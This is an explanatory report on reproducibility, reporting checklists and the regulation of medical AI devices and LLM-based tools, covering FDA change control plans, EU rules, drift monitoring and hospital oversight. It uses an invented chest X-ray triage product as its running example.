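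Software versions matter because an update to a library can change the results. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recommends a file that lists every package with its exact version. It also suggests a container, which packs a program together with the software it depends on.

To train the model again, the team would also need the training and tuning data, the training settings, and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the computer's random choices. Even then, the team might get a slightly different model on different hardware.

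The analysis plan is easy to overlook. Suppose the device labelled 8 of the 240 images with a pneumothorax as "not analysed". Sensitivity is 90% (216 out of 240) if the company counts those images as missed, and 93% (216 out of 232) if it leaves them out. Only a plan written before the test shows which figure the company intended to report.

### Stating availability or sharing the material

A checklist item on code availability can call for authors to share their code or only to state whether it is available. Authors can satisfy the weaker version by writing "The code is not available."

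In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask authors to "provide details of the availability of the study data" and of the analysis code. Authors must also say where readers can find the protocol, or that they didn't prepare one. The item on the model goes further, calling for enough detail, such as a formula, code or a programming interface, for others to make predictions for new patients. But authors may also report restrictions, and "proprietary" is one of the examples.

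Collins and colleagues say, outside the checklist, that authors should deposit additional study materials in repositories with permanent free access. An editor who checks only the numbered items would not enforce this.

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) adapt the guideline to large language models in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They ask for details that older checklists lack, including the random seed and the temperature setting. For data and code, they too ask only about availability. Their items on the protocol and registration apply only to studies that evaluate a model in a health care setting. An expert panel reviews TRIPOD-LLM, a "living" guideline, every three months, so authors should say which version they used.

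CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials and adds 11 items to the general CONSORT 2010 checklist, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. One item covers whether and how readers can access the AI system or its code. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early clinical evaluations of decision support systems, in which they are first used with real patients on a small scale. It calls for researchers to disclose whether and how data and code are available.

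CHART (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. It asks authors to provide a study protocol, which appears to mean the document itself. But *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed copy from a study of five chatbots, has "N/A" beside that item.

Researchers who complete the original MI-CLAIM checklist (2020) or its generative version, MI-CLAIM-GEN, choose a tier of openness. In MI-CLAIM-GEN, tier 1 is complete sharing of code and data, including every prompt the researchers tested. Tier 2A is complete code with synthetic data, tier 2B is code alone, and tier 3 is no sharing. Miao and colleagues write that researchers should provide all code and data. Researchers can still complete the checklist by choosing tier 3, but readers can then see immediately that the study has the lowest grade, without having to interpret a vague sentence about availability.

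| Checklist | Protocol | Data | Code | Model | Settings and versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | State where it is, or that there is none | State availability | State availability | Give details for making new predictions, and any restrictions | Model-building steps and tuning |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Same, but only for evaluations in health care settings | State availability | State availability | Name, version, last date of training | Prompts, seed, temperature, computing power |
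| CONSORT-AI, with CONSORT 2010 | State where it is, if available | No item | State whether and how accessible | State whether and how accessible | Version of the algorithm |
| DECIDE-AI | Refer to any protocol | State if and how available | State if and how available | Version and type of algorithm | Changes during the study |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | No item | Share, or tick a lower tier | Share, or tick "no sharing" | Release weights, "if applicable" | Training settings, hardware, costs; software versions in tier 1 |
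| CHART | Provide it | State where it is | State where it is | State where the parameters are | Name, version, release date |

CLAIM and STARD-AI, which matter more for labels and test data, are also reporting checklists and can't force anyone to share, but a journal can. Wu and colleagues found that papers at conferences with a code-sharing rule linked to code much more often than papers in medical journals, few of which have such a rule.

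### The FDA's "equivalent model"

The FDA asks for the most detailed description of a model. Its 2025 draft guidance says that a company should describe its algorithms and models in enough detail "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The description should cover the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and features, and how the company prepared the data, trained the model and chose any threshold. If the company started from another model, it should also explain how it obtained that model.

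This goes into the software section of the application. US rules protect trade secrets in such files from public disclosure (21 CFR 20.61), so a radiologist can't use them to check the company's paper. FDA reviewers see far more than readers of a journal article, which is public but may omit the code. Outside researchers can't build on what the reviewers see.

The phrase also leaves room for dispute. The FDA doesn't define "equivalent" or specify whether the "model parameters" on its list include every weight. A description of the training data also doesn't provide the X-rays themselves. A practitioner who followed the description using other X-rays would get a different model, which might match the original's sensitivity but miss different patients.

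The company can turn the phrase into a test by giving the description and the training data to an engineer who had no part in the project and asking them to rebuild the model. It would decide in advance how close the rebuilt model's results must be to the original's. If the engineer has to keep asking questions, the description is incomplete. The FDA doesn't ask for such a trial, but it would be an inexpensive way to find gaps before a reviewer does.

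### How often researchers share data and code

Wu and colleagues analysed 2,610 papers on AI in health from 2018 to 2024. They took 2,082 from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and 528 from three conferences on machine learning in health. Of all these papers, 74% relied on private data or did not share their code.

About 60% to 70% of the conference papers used a well-known public data set, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code, and this share changed little over the period. Papers with only industry authors used public data more often than academic papers did. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they counted research hospitals, which have their own patient records, as academic.

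These measurements came from an automated search. A paper counted as sharing code if its main text mentioned GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab, all common places to publish code. It counted as using public data if it named a data set from a list of familiar ones or if the website Papers With Code linked it to one.

The search made many mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand, and their percentages imply the following counts:

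| | Papers that did so | Found by the search | Missed | Wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared code | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The figure of 74% is probably too high because the search missed so many public data sets. But a GitHub link may lead to an empty page or to code that doesn't run, so the share of papers that an outsider could reproduce may be lower than the remaining 26%. A sample of 30 is too small to correct the result precisely, but the errors are unlikely to reverse the main finding that most medical papers don't link to their code.

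Papers with both public data and shared code had on average 110% more citations than papers with neither, but sharing may not be the cause. A popular public data set has many users who might cite a new paper about it, and well-funded teams may find it easier to tidy up their code and to attract attention. Wu and colleagues note that the citation counts of papers with and without code overlap so much that an individual researcher might not notice a difference.

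*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a 2025 review, applied the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist to 23 studies of language models and found that the researchers often left out details of their prompts and seldom reported sharing code. Many of them probably did their work before TRIPOD-LLM appeared in January 2025, so the result is better evidence of earlier reporting habits than of whether researchers follow the checklist.

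*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, published in July 2026, covers only eight studies, but their reporting was no better. Five gave only parts of their prompts, and three gave none. Two reported the model's settings, and one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM.

The largest of these audits, by Gringras and Salahshoor, covered 18,574 evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among the papers whose full text they could search, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Some models can work through a problem before answering, and users can switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models reported which setting the researchers had used.

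### Recording a study of a hosted language model

Many researchers test a language model that runs on its developer's computers. They can't publish the weights, so anyone reproducing the study has to rely on their record of what they did. REFINE, a checklist for studies of foundation models, gives the most detailed instructions for this record and takes its examples mostly from radiology. The table applies these instructions, with some additions from other checklists, to an invented study of the pneumothorax company's chat window.

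| What to record | Example | Where the request appears |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The full identifier with its date, as well as the product name | REFINE, TRIPOD-LLM, CHART |
| Date of the test | 3, 4 and 5 November 2026 | TRIPOD-LLM, for closed models |
| Route | The developer's programming interface | REFINE |
| Prompts | The full text of the standing instructions and all 300 questions | REFINE |
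| Rejected prompts | Four earlier versions of the instructions, with their results | MI-CLAIM-GEN |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 17, limit of 800 tokens | REFINE, TRIPOD-LLM |
| Reasoning and tools | Reasoning on, web search off | Partly REFINE |
| Memory | A new conversation for each question | REFINE |
| Runs and selection | Five runs per question, all of them scored | REFINE |

Using the test questions to pick the best of many prompts inflates the score, just as using them to pick the best of many model versions does. Miao and colleagues therefore advise choosing the prompt on separate data, and cite earlier studies that set aside 5% of their data or at least 50 to 100 samples.

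Gringras and Salahshoor propose another checklist, VERSIO-AI, with 13 items on the model and how researchers used it. They go too far in arguing that existing guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, don't apply to a simple test of an existing model on a practical task. Gallifant and colleagues list "assessing or testing an existing LLM" among the study designs TRIPOD-LLM covers. The stronger argument for VERSIO-AI is that researchers outside medicine have little reason to look for a medical checklist.

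Even recording the exact model version may not make a study reproducible, because nobody outside the developer can run that version once the developer withdraws it. The identifier then only shows that the model no longer exists. A product name is worse, because the product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out.

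*Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, published in September 2026, describes a test of five chatbots on root canal treatment, run on 9, 16 and 23 July 2025. The paper gives these exact dates and, for DeepSeek, a specific version number, but it identifies ChatGPT only as "GPT-4o", a name that OpenAI used for several versions. A reader who repeated the questions 14 months later could not tell whether a different answer came from a new version or from the ordinary variation between runs.

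Researchers can limit the damage by publishing every answer they received, so that another team can rescore the answers and check the published percentages, although it can't generate the same answers again. In the invented study, 300 questions with five runs each would produce 1,500 answers, which fit in a small file. Researchers can also put the same questions to an open model whose weights anyone can store. That would not reproduce the result for the commercial product, but it would give later teams a fixed point of comparison.

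Researchers can also make narrower claims. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes its results as outputs from a defined period and warns against reading them as a permanent ranking of the underlying models. This is more accurate than a title saying that "AI" can or can't answer patients' questions.

### Patient privacy and trade secrets

Hospitals often can't publish patients' X-rays, and removing the names may not be enough to protect patients' identities. A neighbour could recognise a 97-year-old with a collapsed lung at a named hospital in a given month. Releasing model weights can pose a similar risk because a model may memorise parts of its training data. Miao and colleagues encourage researchers to release weights, but to treat them as carefully as clinical data by using secure repositories and use agreements.

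Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold code than data. Wu and colleagues write that sharing code generally poses no privacy risk, and they want academic researchers to be required to share it. The main exception is code that accidentally contains patient details, which a check before publication can catch.

Companies may also withhold code because they see transparency as a competitive risk. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports this concern from a workshop of 29 researchers. Their account of companies' motives is second-hand but plausible, since a competitor with the pneumothorax model's weights and code could copy the product. Publishing the code that calculates sensitivity doesn't carry this risk, because any statistician could write it. TRIPOD+AI has separate items for the analysis code and the model, so a company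 can publish the analysis code and explain why it withholds the model.

Between full publication and complete secrecy, there are several compromises:

- **Controlled access.** Researchers apply for the data and sign an agreement on how they will use them. PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, distributes some hospital records in this way. An approved team can reproduce the figures in full.
- **Outside code on closed data.** The data stay on a secure computer, outsiders send their programs to it, and only the results leave. Bürger and colleagues cite a subscription platform from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where developers can train and validate models on anonymised records.
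- **A closed program on outside data.** The company releases software that others can run on their own patients without seeing the code. This tests whether the result holds elsewhere, but it can't reproduce the original figure without the original images.
- **Independent inspection.** A third party examines the code and publishes its findings. Participants in the workshop also proposed that journal reviewers check that the code runs before publication.
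- **Synthetic or sample data.** Outsiders can see whether the code runs and what it does, but they will not get the published figures.

The original MI-CLAIM had separate tiers for sharing a closed program and for allowing independent inspection. The generative version omits both, leaving only complete sharing of the code or no sharing. A company that let an outside laboratory inspect its code would have to tick the same box as one that showed its code to nobody. Restoring those tiers would give companies some credit for partial openness.

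The workshop participants listed secure computers and data sets that keep changing among the barriers to reproducibility. If a hospital adds new patients every week and updates its software every month, a team that tries to reproduce a study a year later will get different figures even with the right code. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep an unchanged copy of the test data and software for each published study.

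Without publishing any images or code, the pneumothorax company could release a table with one row for each test patient, giving the software's score, the reference label, an age band and the type of X-ray unit. Anyone could then recompute the 216, the confidence intervals and the results for portable units, or see how a different threshold would have changed the results. To make patients harder to identify, the company should leave out each patient's hospital and combine the oldest age bands, since only 14 people over 85 in its data had a pneumothorax. To check that the software produced those scores, an independent team would have to run it on the original images under a controlled-access agreement.

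## Keeping the device within what was tested after release

A company's test results apply to one version of its software, used on certain patients with certain X-ray units. After release, the pneumothorax company may retrain its model, a hospital may buy new X-ray units, or staff may start running the software on children.

| What changes | What may no longer be true | What the frameworks prescribe |
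|---|---|---|
| The company updates the model | The test results, which describe the old version | A record in the quality system, a change authorised in advance, or a new application |
| A hospital's equipment or patients change | The claim that the test data match the intended use | Monitoring, then retesting or retraining |
| Staff use the device for other patients | The intended-use statement | Measures to prevent that use, or a new application to cover it |

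### How a predetermined change control plan works

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For smaller changes, it only has to keep documentation in its quality system. Retraining a model can easily count as significant, so a company that retrains every year might have to submit a new 510(k) every year.

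In December 2022, Congress added an alternative, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can now authorise a list of future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps them:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also covers how often the company expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
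2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria for each change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes and suggests a table that links each one to its methods. A reviewer can then see immediately if a change has no test.

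To make a change, the company first checks that the plan lists it and then follows the protocol. If the new version meets the criteria, the company can release it, update the labelling and record what it did. If the new version fails, the company must record the failure and keep the old version. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The FDA wants companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If each update were compared only with its predecessor, five updates that each lost two percentage points of sensitivity might all pass, even though sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%.

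The FDA sets no minimum performance for these tests. Its examples use placeholders such as "x%", and it asks companies to supply specific criteria whenever possible. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company's figures become enforceable. A device that departs from its plan would generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

### Changes that a plan can't cover

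By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a new disease or patient group.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the pneumothorax product. The software flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Its plan covers retraining to raise sensitivity and adding compatible X-ray machines, so the manufacturer can do both without a new application. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the software to find pneumothorax as well. Adding this function requires a new application, even though it is as accurate as the old one.

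A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't follow the protocol. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard from the one it described, so it needs a new application. The pneumothorax company should not promise three radiologists per image unless it expects to be able to hire them for every update.

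For the pneumothorax software, the limits would probably fall as follows:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more X-rays from the same types of unit | Yes |
| Adding X-ray units that meet stated specifications | Yes |
| Improving performance in people over 85 | Yes, since they are already in the intended population |
| Adding children | No |
| Adding emergency doctors as users | Probably not |
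| Flagging misplaced feeding tubes | No |

Changing the plan itself will also usually require a new application.

### Retraining for a new X-ray unit

Suppose several hospitals buy portable X-ray units from a manufacturer that isn't listed in the software company's instructions. The software labels images from these units "not analysed". Under its authorised plan, the company may add portable units that meet certain image specifications.

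The company retrains its model on images from the new unit. For the test, it collects another 7,500 X-rays from the unit at hospitals that supplied no training data, and 150 of them (2%) show a pneumothorax. Radiologists label them in the same way as in the original test. The plan set these limits before the company collected any images:

| Test | Limit | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
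| Sensitivity on the new unit | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% | 120 of 150 (73% to 86%): fails | 135 of 150 (84% to 94%): passes |
| Specificity on the new unit | Lower end of the 95% interval above 94% | 88%: fails | 95.0% (lower end 94.5%): passes |
| Sensitivity on the original units | 95% interval rules out a loss of 5 points or more | Baseline, 216 of 240 | 212 of 240: passes |

With 150 cases, the first limit means that the model must find at least 130. A reviewer can check this without any further judgement.

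The third limit exists because a model can get worse at an old task while learning a new one. On the 240 original cases, the retrained model misses nine that the old one found and finds five that the old one missed. That is a net loss of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.7 to a gain of 1.4. The model passes, but one more missed case would have made it fail. The full plan would also limit loss of specificity on the original units.

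The company has now used the 240 original cases twice. Each further use makes them more like tuning data, so after several updates it would need new cases.

The four emergency departments in the company's original test performed 12,480 adult examinations in a year, so they would need about seven months to collect 7,500 X-rays, even if they used only the new unit. Their patients would not benefit from the software during that time. The company could save time by searching archives for cases of pneumothorax, but it would have to check that these were as hard to detect as the cases doctors see in routine practice.

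Before release, the company adds the new unit to the instructions and tells users how performance has changed. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to the previous version, if applicable. For example, the company might return to it if the share of flagged images doubles at any hospital within a week of the update.

### Planned changes in the EU

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act is a brief counterpart to the US plan. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the initial conformity assessment, the change is not a "substantial modification" and requires no new assessment.

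The company's engineers retrain the pneumothorax model rather than letting it learn while in use. But Article 3 defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so planned retraining should be exempt too. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will continue to comply. The FDA also asks for acceptance criteria and an assessment of how the changes affect one another, which Annex IV doesn't specifically require.

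A company that relies on the exemption for products already on sale before August 2028 can't use this route, because it will have had no AI Act assessment in which to plan its changes.

The Medical Device Regulation has no provision for authorising changes in advance. A company must tell its notified body about any substantial changes it plans to make to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides what to assess. The pneumothorax company could show its US plan to the notified body and ask which updates it would want to examine, but the regulation doesn't entitle the company to an answer that covers future versions.

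### Keeping track of versions

Suppose a hospital complains in June that the software missed a collapsed lung in March. To investigate, the company needs to know which version analysed the image, what threshold it used and what data it was trained on.

In its draft N93, IMDRF expects a manufacturer's quality system to keep training data and model versions traceable, especially if the model adapts to new data during use. It lists poor version control among the risks manufacturers should consider, but does not specify what a record must contain. The FDA is a little more concrete in its guidance on change plans, where it asks how users will see the version when they review an output. It also notes that if a device must carry a unique device identifier (the code that distinguishes one model of a device from another), each new version needs a new identifier.

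A reviewer could test the records by choosing an old flag at random and asking the company to reproduce it. The right version of the pneumothorax software should give the original image the same score. If it doesn't, the record is missing something that affects the result.

### When the equipment, patients or use change

Drift is a change over time in the input data or setting that can alter a device's performance. A hospital might replace its X-ray units or begin to treat older patients. The software stays the same, so no update triggers a new test.

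IMDRF lists data drift among the risks and sees monitoring after release as a way to detect it. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks whether manufacturers have a risk-based plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. The agency is still working out how to measure such performance and has sought public comments, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device throughout its life.

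The cheapest thing to monitor is the share of images that the software flags, because this requires no diagnosis. But it reveals some problems much better than others. In the earlier example, the software flags 67 of every 1,000 emergency X-rays, of which 18 show a pneumothorax and 49 don't. An emergency department with 260 X-rays a month would see about 17 flags:

| | Flags per month |
|---|---|
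| Normal performance | 17 |
| Specificity falls from 95% to 88% | 35 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 16 |

Staff would soon notice the extra false alarms, but they would not realize from the number of flags that the software had started to miss four in ten collapsed lungs.

The hospital can find missed cases by comparing the flags with the radiologists' final reports, which exist anyway because a radiologist reads every image. But one department has only about five cases a month. Software with 90% sensitivity would miss two or more of five in about 8% of months, or roughly one month a year. A monthly check at a single hospital will therefore either raise false alarms or overlook all but the worst failures.

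Use on other patients is easier to detect. The company can check the software's log for patients under 18, X-rays from other departments and examinations from unlisted units. If hospitals often use the software on ward patients, the company can block those images, or test the software on ward patients and apply to include them. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require EU hospitals to follow the instructions for high-risk systems. Where hospitals control the input data, they will have to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

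### Updates by a foundation model's supplier

The pneumothorax company decides when its own model changes. If it added a chat window, the chat would run on a foundation model, a large general model from another company, and that supplier could change the model without asking. A doctor might then get different advice about the same X-ray from one day to the next, even though the device maker had changed nothing.

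A predetermined change control plan doesn't fit a supplier's updates well. The plan describes changes that the manufacturer intends to make and will test before release, whereas a supplier's update could reach doctors before the manufacturer knows about it. IMDRF lists changes in third-party, general-purpose models as a risk to a device's performance. Lenz points out a similar gap in US quality rules. After release, a design change triggers new testing under those rules, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change.

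In its August 2026 discussion paper, which has no regulatory force, the FDA considers using the tests from the original application as a baseline. Hall Render explains that the manufacturer would rerun them after a change to the model, the prompts or the safeguards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that oversight of changes could range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before release. The FDA has asked for advice on which changes could be handled within the quality system.

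Repeating the tests helps only if the manufacturer knows that something has changed. The FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to suppliers' updates, for example through contracts and technical controls (Covington). Innolitics advises companies to negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version. This gives them time to test the next version, but the supplier will probably withdraw the old one eventually. A company that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this problem.

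Innolitics also proposed in 2024 that companies rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This is a sensible precaution, but a language model's answers can vary without any update. Suppose the company asks the chat window the same 300 questions every night, and the recommended action differs from the baseline on three of them on average. If the questions vary independently, five or more differences will occur by chance on nearly one night in five, so five would not be a reason for alarm, but twelve would be strong evidence of a change. The company needs to measure the usual variation before release to decide how many differences should trigger an alarm.

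### The proposed master file

A device maker often knows little about how a supplier built the model its device uses. The FDA is considering a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", which the supplier would send to the agency in confidence. A device maker with the supplier's permission could then refer to the file in an application. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares the file to an arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its ingredients, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

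According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results by subgroup and commitments about updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

The file would help reviewers more than device makers. The supplier would send it directly to the FDA, so the device maker might never see it and would still need a contract to be sure of hearing about updates. Innolitics reports that the FDA also acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier with many medical customers might find one file less work than answering each customer separately, but a supplier that earns little from medicine has no obvious reason to take part.

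### Less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before release if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, checks for drift and independent clinicians' reviews of a sample of real conversations. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision, though those systems would need testing too.

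Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release measures one version at one time and can bankrupt a company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, but its point about a single version is correct, particularly when a supplier can replace the model.

The main objection is that monitoring finds an error only after the device has made it with a real patient. That may be acceptable for advice about a mild rash, but not for insulin doses, where one wrong answer can cause serious harm within hours. Lenz also doubts that much will change in practice. FDA guidance on other devices already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

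### What professional bodies ask of hospitals

A hospital that buys authorised software doesn't know how well it will work on the hospital's own equipment and patients. Two documents offer general advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) presents the joint position of five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025) covers all kinds of AI in hospitals. It was written by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops best practices with health care providers and technology companies.

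| | Radiology societies, 2024 | Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing before use | Evaluate accuracy on the target population | Ask whether the vendor will tune or validate the tool on a representative sample |
| Testing after release | Monitor for drift, with more attention to autonomous or adaptive systems | Test regularly, and more often if the tool informs or drives clinical decisions |
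| Responsibility | May extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician | Discuss responsibility for monitoring when agreeing the contract |

The radiology societies are firmer about testing before use than the Joint Commission and CHAI are. Brady and colleagues say it is important to evaluate accuracy on the target population. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask whether the vendor is willing to help, and a hospital would have followed that advice even if the vendor said no.

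A hospital could, for example, test the pneumothorax software on its own archived X-rays. If it took 3,120 emergency X-rays a year, the past year's archive would contain about 62 cases of pneumothorax. If the software found 56 of them, its sensitivity there would be 90%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 95%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem with the hospital's equipment. The original reports could supply the labels with little extra work, although they would repeat the first radiologist's mistakes.

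The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to decide how often to retest a tool by considering how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. They also ask for a channel through which vendors can announce updates, since an update may call for an extra check. This advice is useful for the chat window, but it sets no interval for repeat testing, so a hospital that tests the window once every five years could still claim to follow a "risk-based" schedule.

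In 2026, CHAI published a set of more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission started a voluntary certification programme for hospitals (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the programme assesses how a hospital governs and monitors AI, and doesn't certify individual products. A hospital's certification therefore doesn't show that the pneumothorax software works there.

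### Who should monitor the device, and who should pay

The Joint Commission and CHAI say that the hospital, an outside firm or the vendor may provide the resources for monitoring, but they don't say who should pay for them. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* notes that legal responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled between hospitals, vendors and clinicians.

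Health care provider groups told the FDA in comments on the discussion paper that manufacturers should take on more of the work, because the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

A manufacturer is better placed than a single hospital to check for missed cases. One hospital sees about five cases of pneumothorax a month, but a manufacturer with 50 such customers could collect 250, more than in its original test. It could also spread the cost of the analysis across those customers. A small hospital would have to pay for its own analysis and would learn little from so few cases.

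But manufacturers can't do this alone, because they need the radiologists' final diagnoses, which only hospitals have. Hospitals also know first when they are about to buy new X-ray units or extend the software to another ward. If the software fails at one hospital out of 50, the average for all of them will hardly change, so manufacturers have to examine each hospital's results separately.

The contract for the pneumothorax software could divide the work accordingly. The hospital would send the final diagnosis for each X-ray every month, without patients' names, and give 30 days' notice of new equipment. The company would pay for the analysis, report the hospital's results every quarter and announce each update before installing it. The contract should also name the person at the hospital who can switch the software off.

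## Judging a finished file from outside

A hospital that wants to buy the pneumothorax software can't read the company's FDA application or its European technical file. Neither can the radiologists who will use the software, or researchers who want to study it. They have to rely on public documents and on whatever the company agrees to send them.

### What outsiders can see in the United States

The most useful public document is usually the 510(k) summary. The manufacturer writes it, and the FDA publishes it in an online database with the clearance letter and the indications for use. Under 21 CFR 807.92, the summary must be detailed enough to explain why the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The regulation doesn't specifically require it to report the size of the test set, the number of hospitals or repeat testing. A manufacturer can instead file a statement promising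 to send its safety and effectiveness information, minus trade secrets, to anyone within 30 days of a request (21 CFR 807.93).

The FDA's 2025 draft has a chapter on public summaries. One appendix gives an example of a model card, a short description of a model in a standard format that typically covers its purpose, data, performance and limitations. Another appendix shows a complete 510(k) summary with a card in it. If every manufacturer used the same card, a hospital could compare two products line by line. But the FDA only recommends the card, so a company with weak data could leave it out.

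For triage software, the labelling is a better source than the summary. The special controls require the labelling to describe the test data and the results, with their statistical uncertainty and a breakdown by factors such as imaging equipment. A hospital should therefore ask for the full instructions first. If the instructions for a pneumothorax product don't describe the test data, the company may be breaking a binding rule.

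### What outsiders can see in the European Union

The EU's public database of medical devices, Eudamed, is mainly a register. A hospital can use it to look up a device's manufacturer, its risk class and the notified body that issued its certificate. It has no field for the number of patients in the test set or the hospitals that supplied the data.

Article 32 of the Medical Device Regulation also requires a public "summary of safety and clinical performance", but only for implants and for devices in class III, the highest class. The summary covers the intended purpose, the clinical evaluation and the remaining risks. A notified body checks it before it appears in Eudamed.

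The dispute over how to classify the pneumothorax software therefore also affects what the public can read. The company has to publish a summary only if it and its notified body settle on class III rather than class IIa or IIb. A European hospital considering a class IIa product that is also sold in the United States may learn more about it from the American database, provided it checks that both markets have the same version.

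### The US rule on source attributes

US hospitals have had another source of information about some AI tools, but they are about to lose it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. The programme's decision-support criterion took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). It required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 "source attributes" of the tool.

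Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these attributes, which covered the tool's developer and funding source, its purpose and the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the rule covered any technology that supports decisions with a model derived from training or example data, whatever its purpose or level of risk, so it could apply to tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. But developers had to provide the attributes only when they supplied the tool as part of certified health-record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The pneumothorax company sells its product separately, to work with a hospital's image archive,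 so the rule probably never applied to it.

ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). It adopted that part of the proposal in full in October 2026 (Pennic 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification. ONC was more cautious about the rest of the programme, removing only 14 of the 60 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34 (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that follow on 1 January (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

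According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the real readers of the cards were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

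The commenters have the better argument. A purchasing committee may read a card only once, but its decision can affect every patient in the hospital. If doctors on a night shift rarely click on the card, that is a good reason to take it off their screens, but ONC could have done that and still required developers to write it. The FDA can't fill the whole gap, because Congress removed some decision support tools from its authority. For those tools, a hospital may now find neither an FDA summary nor a list of source attributes.

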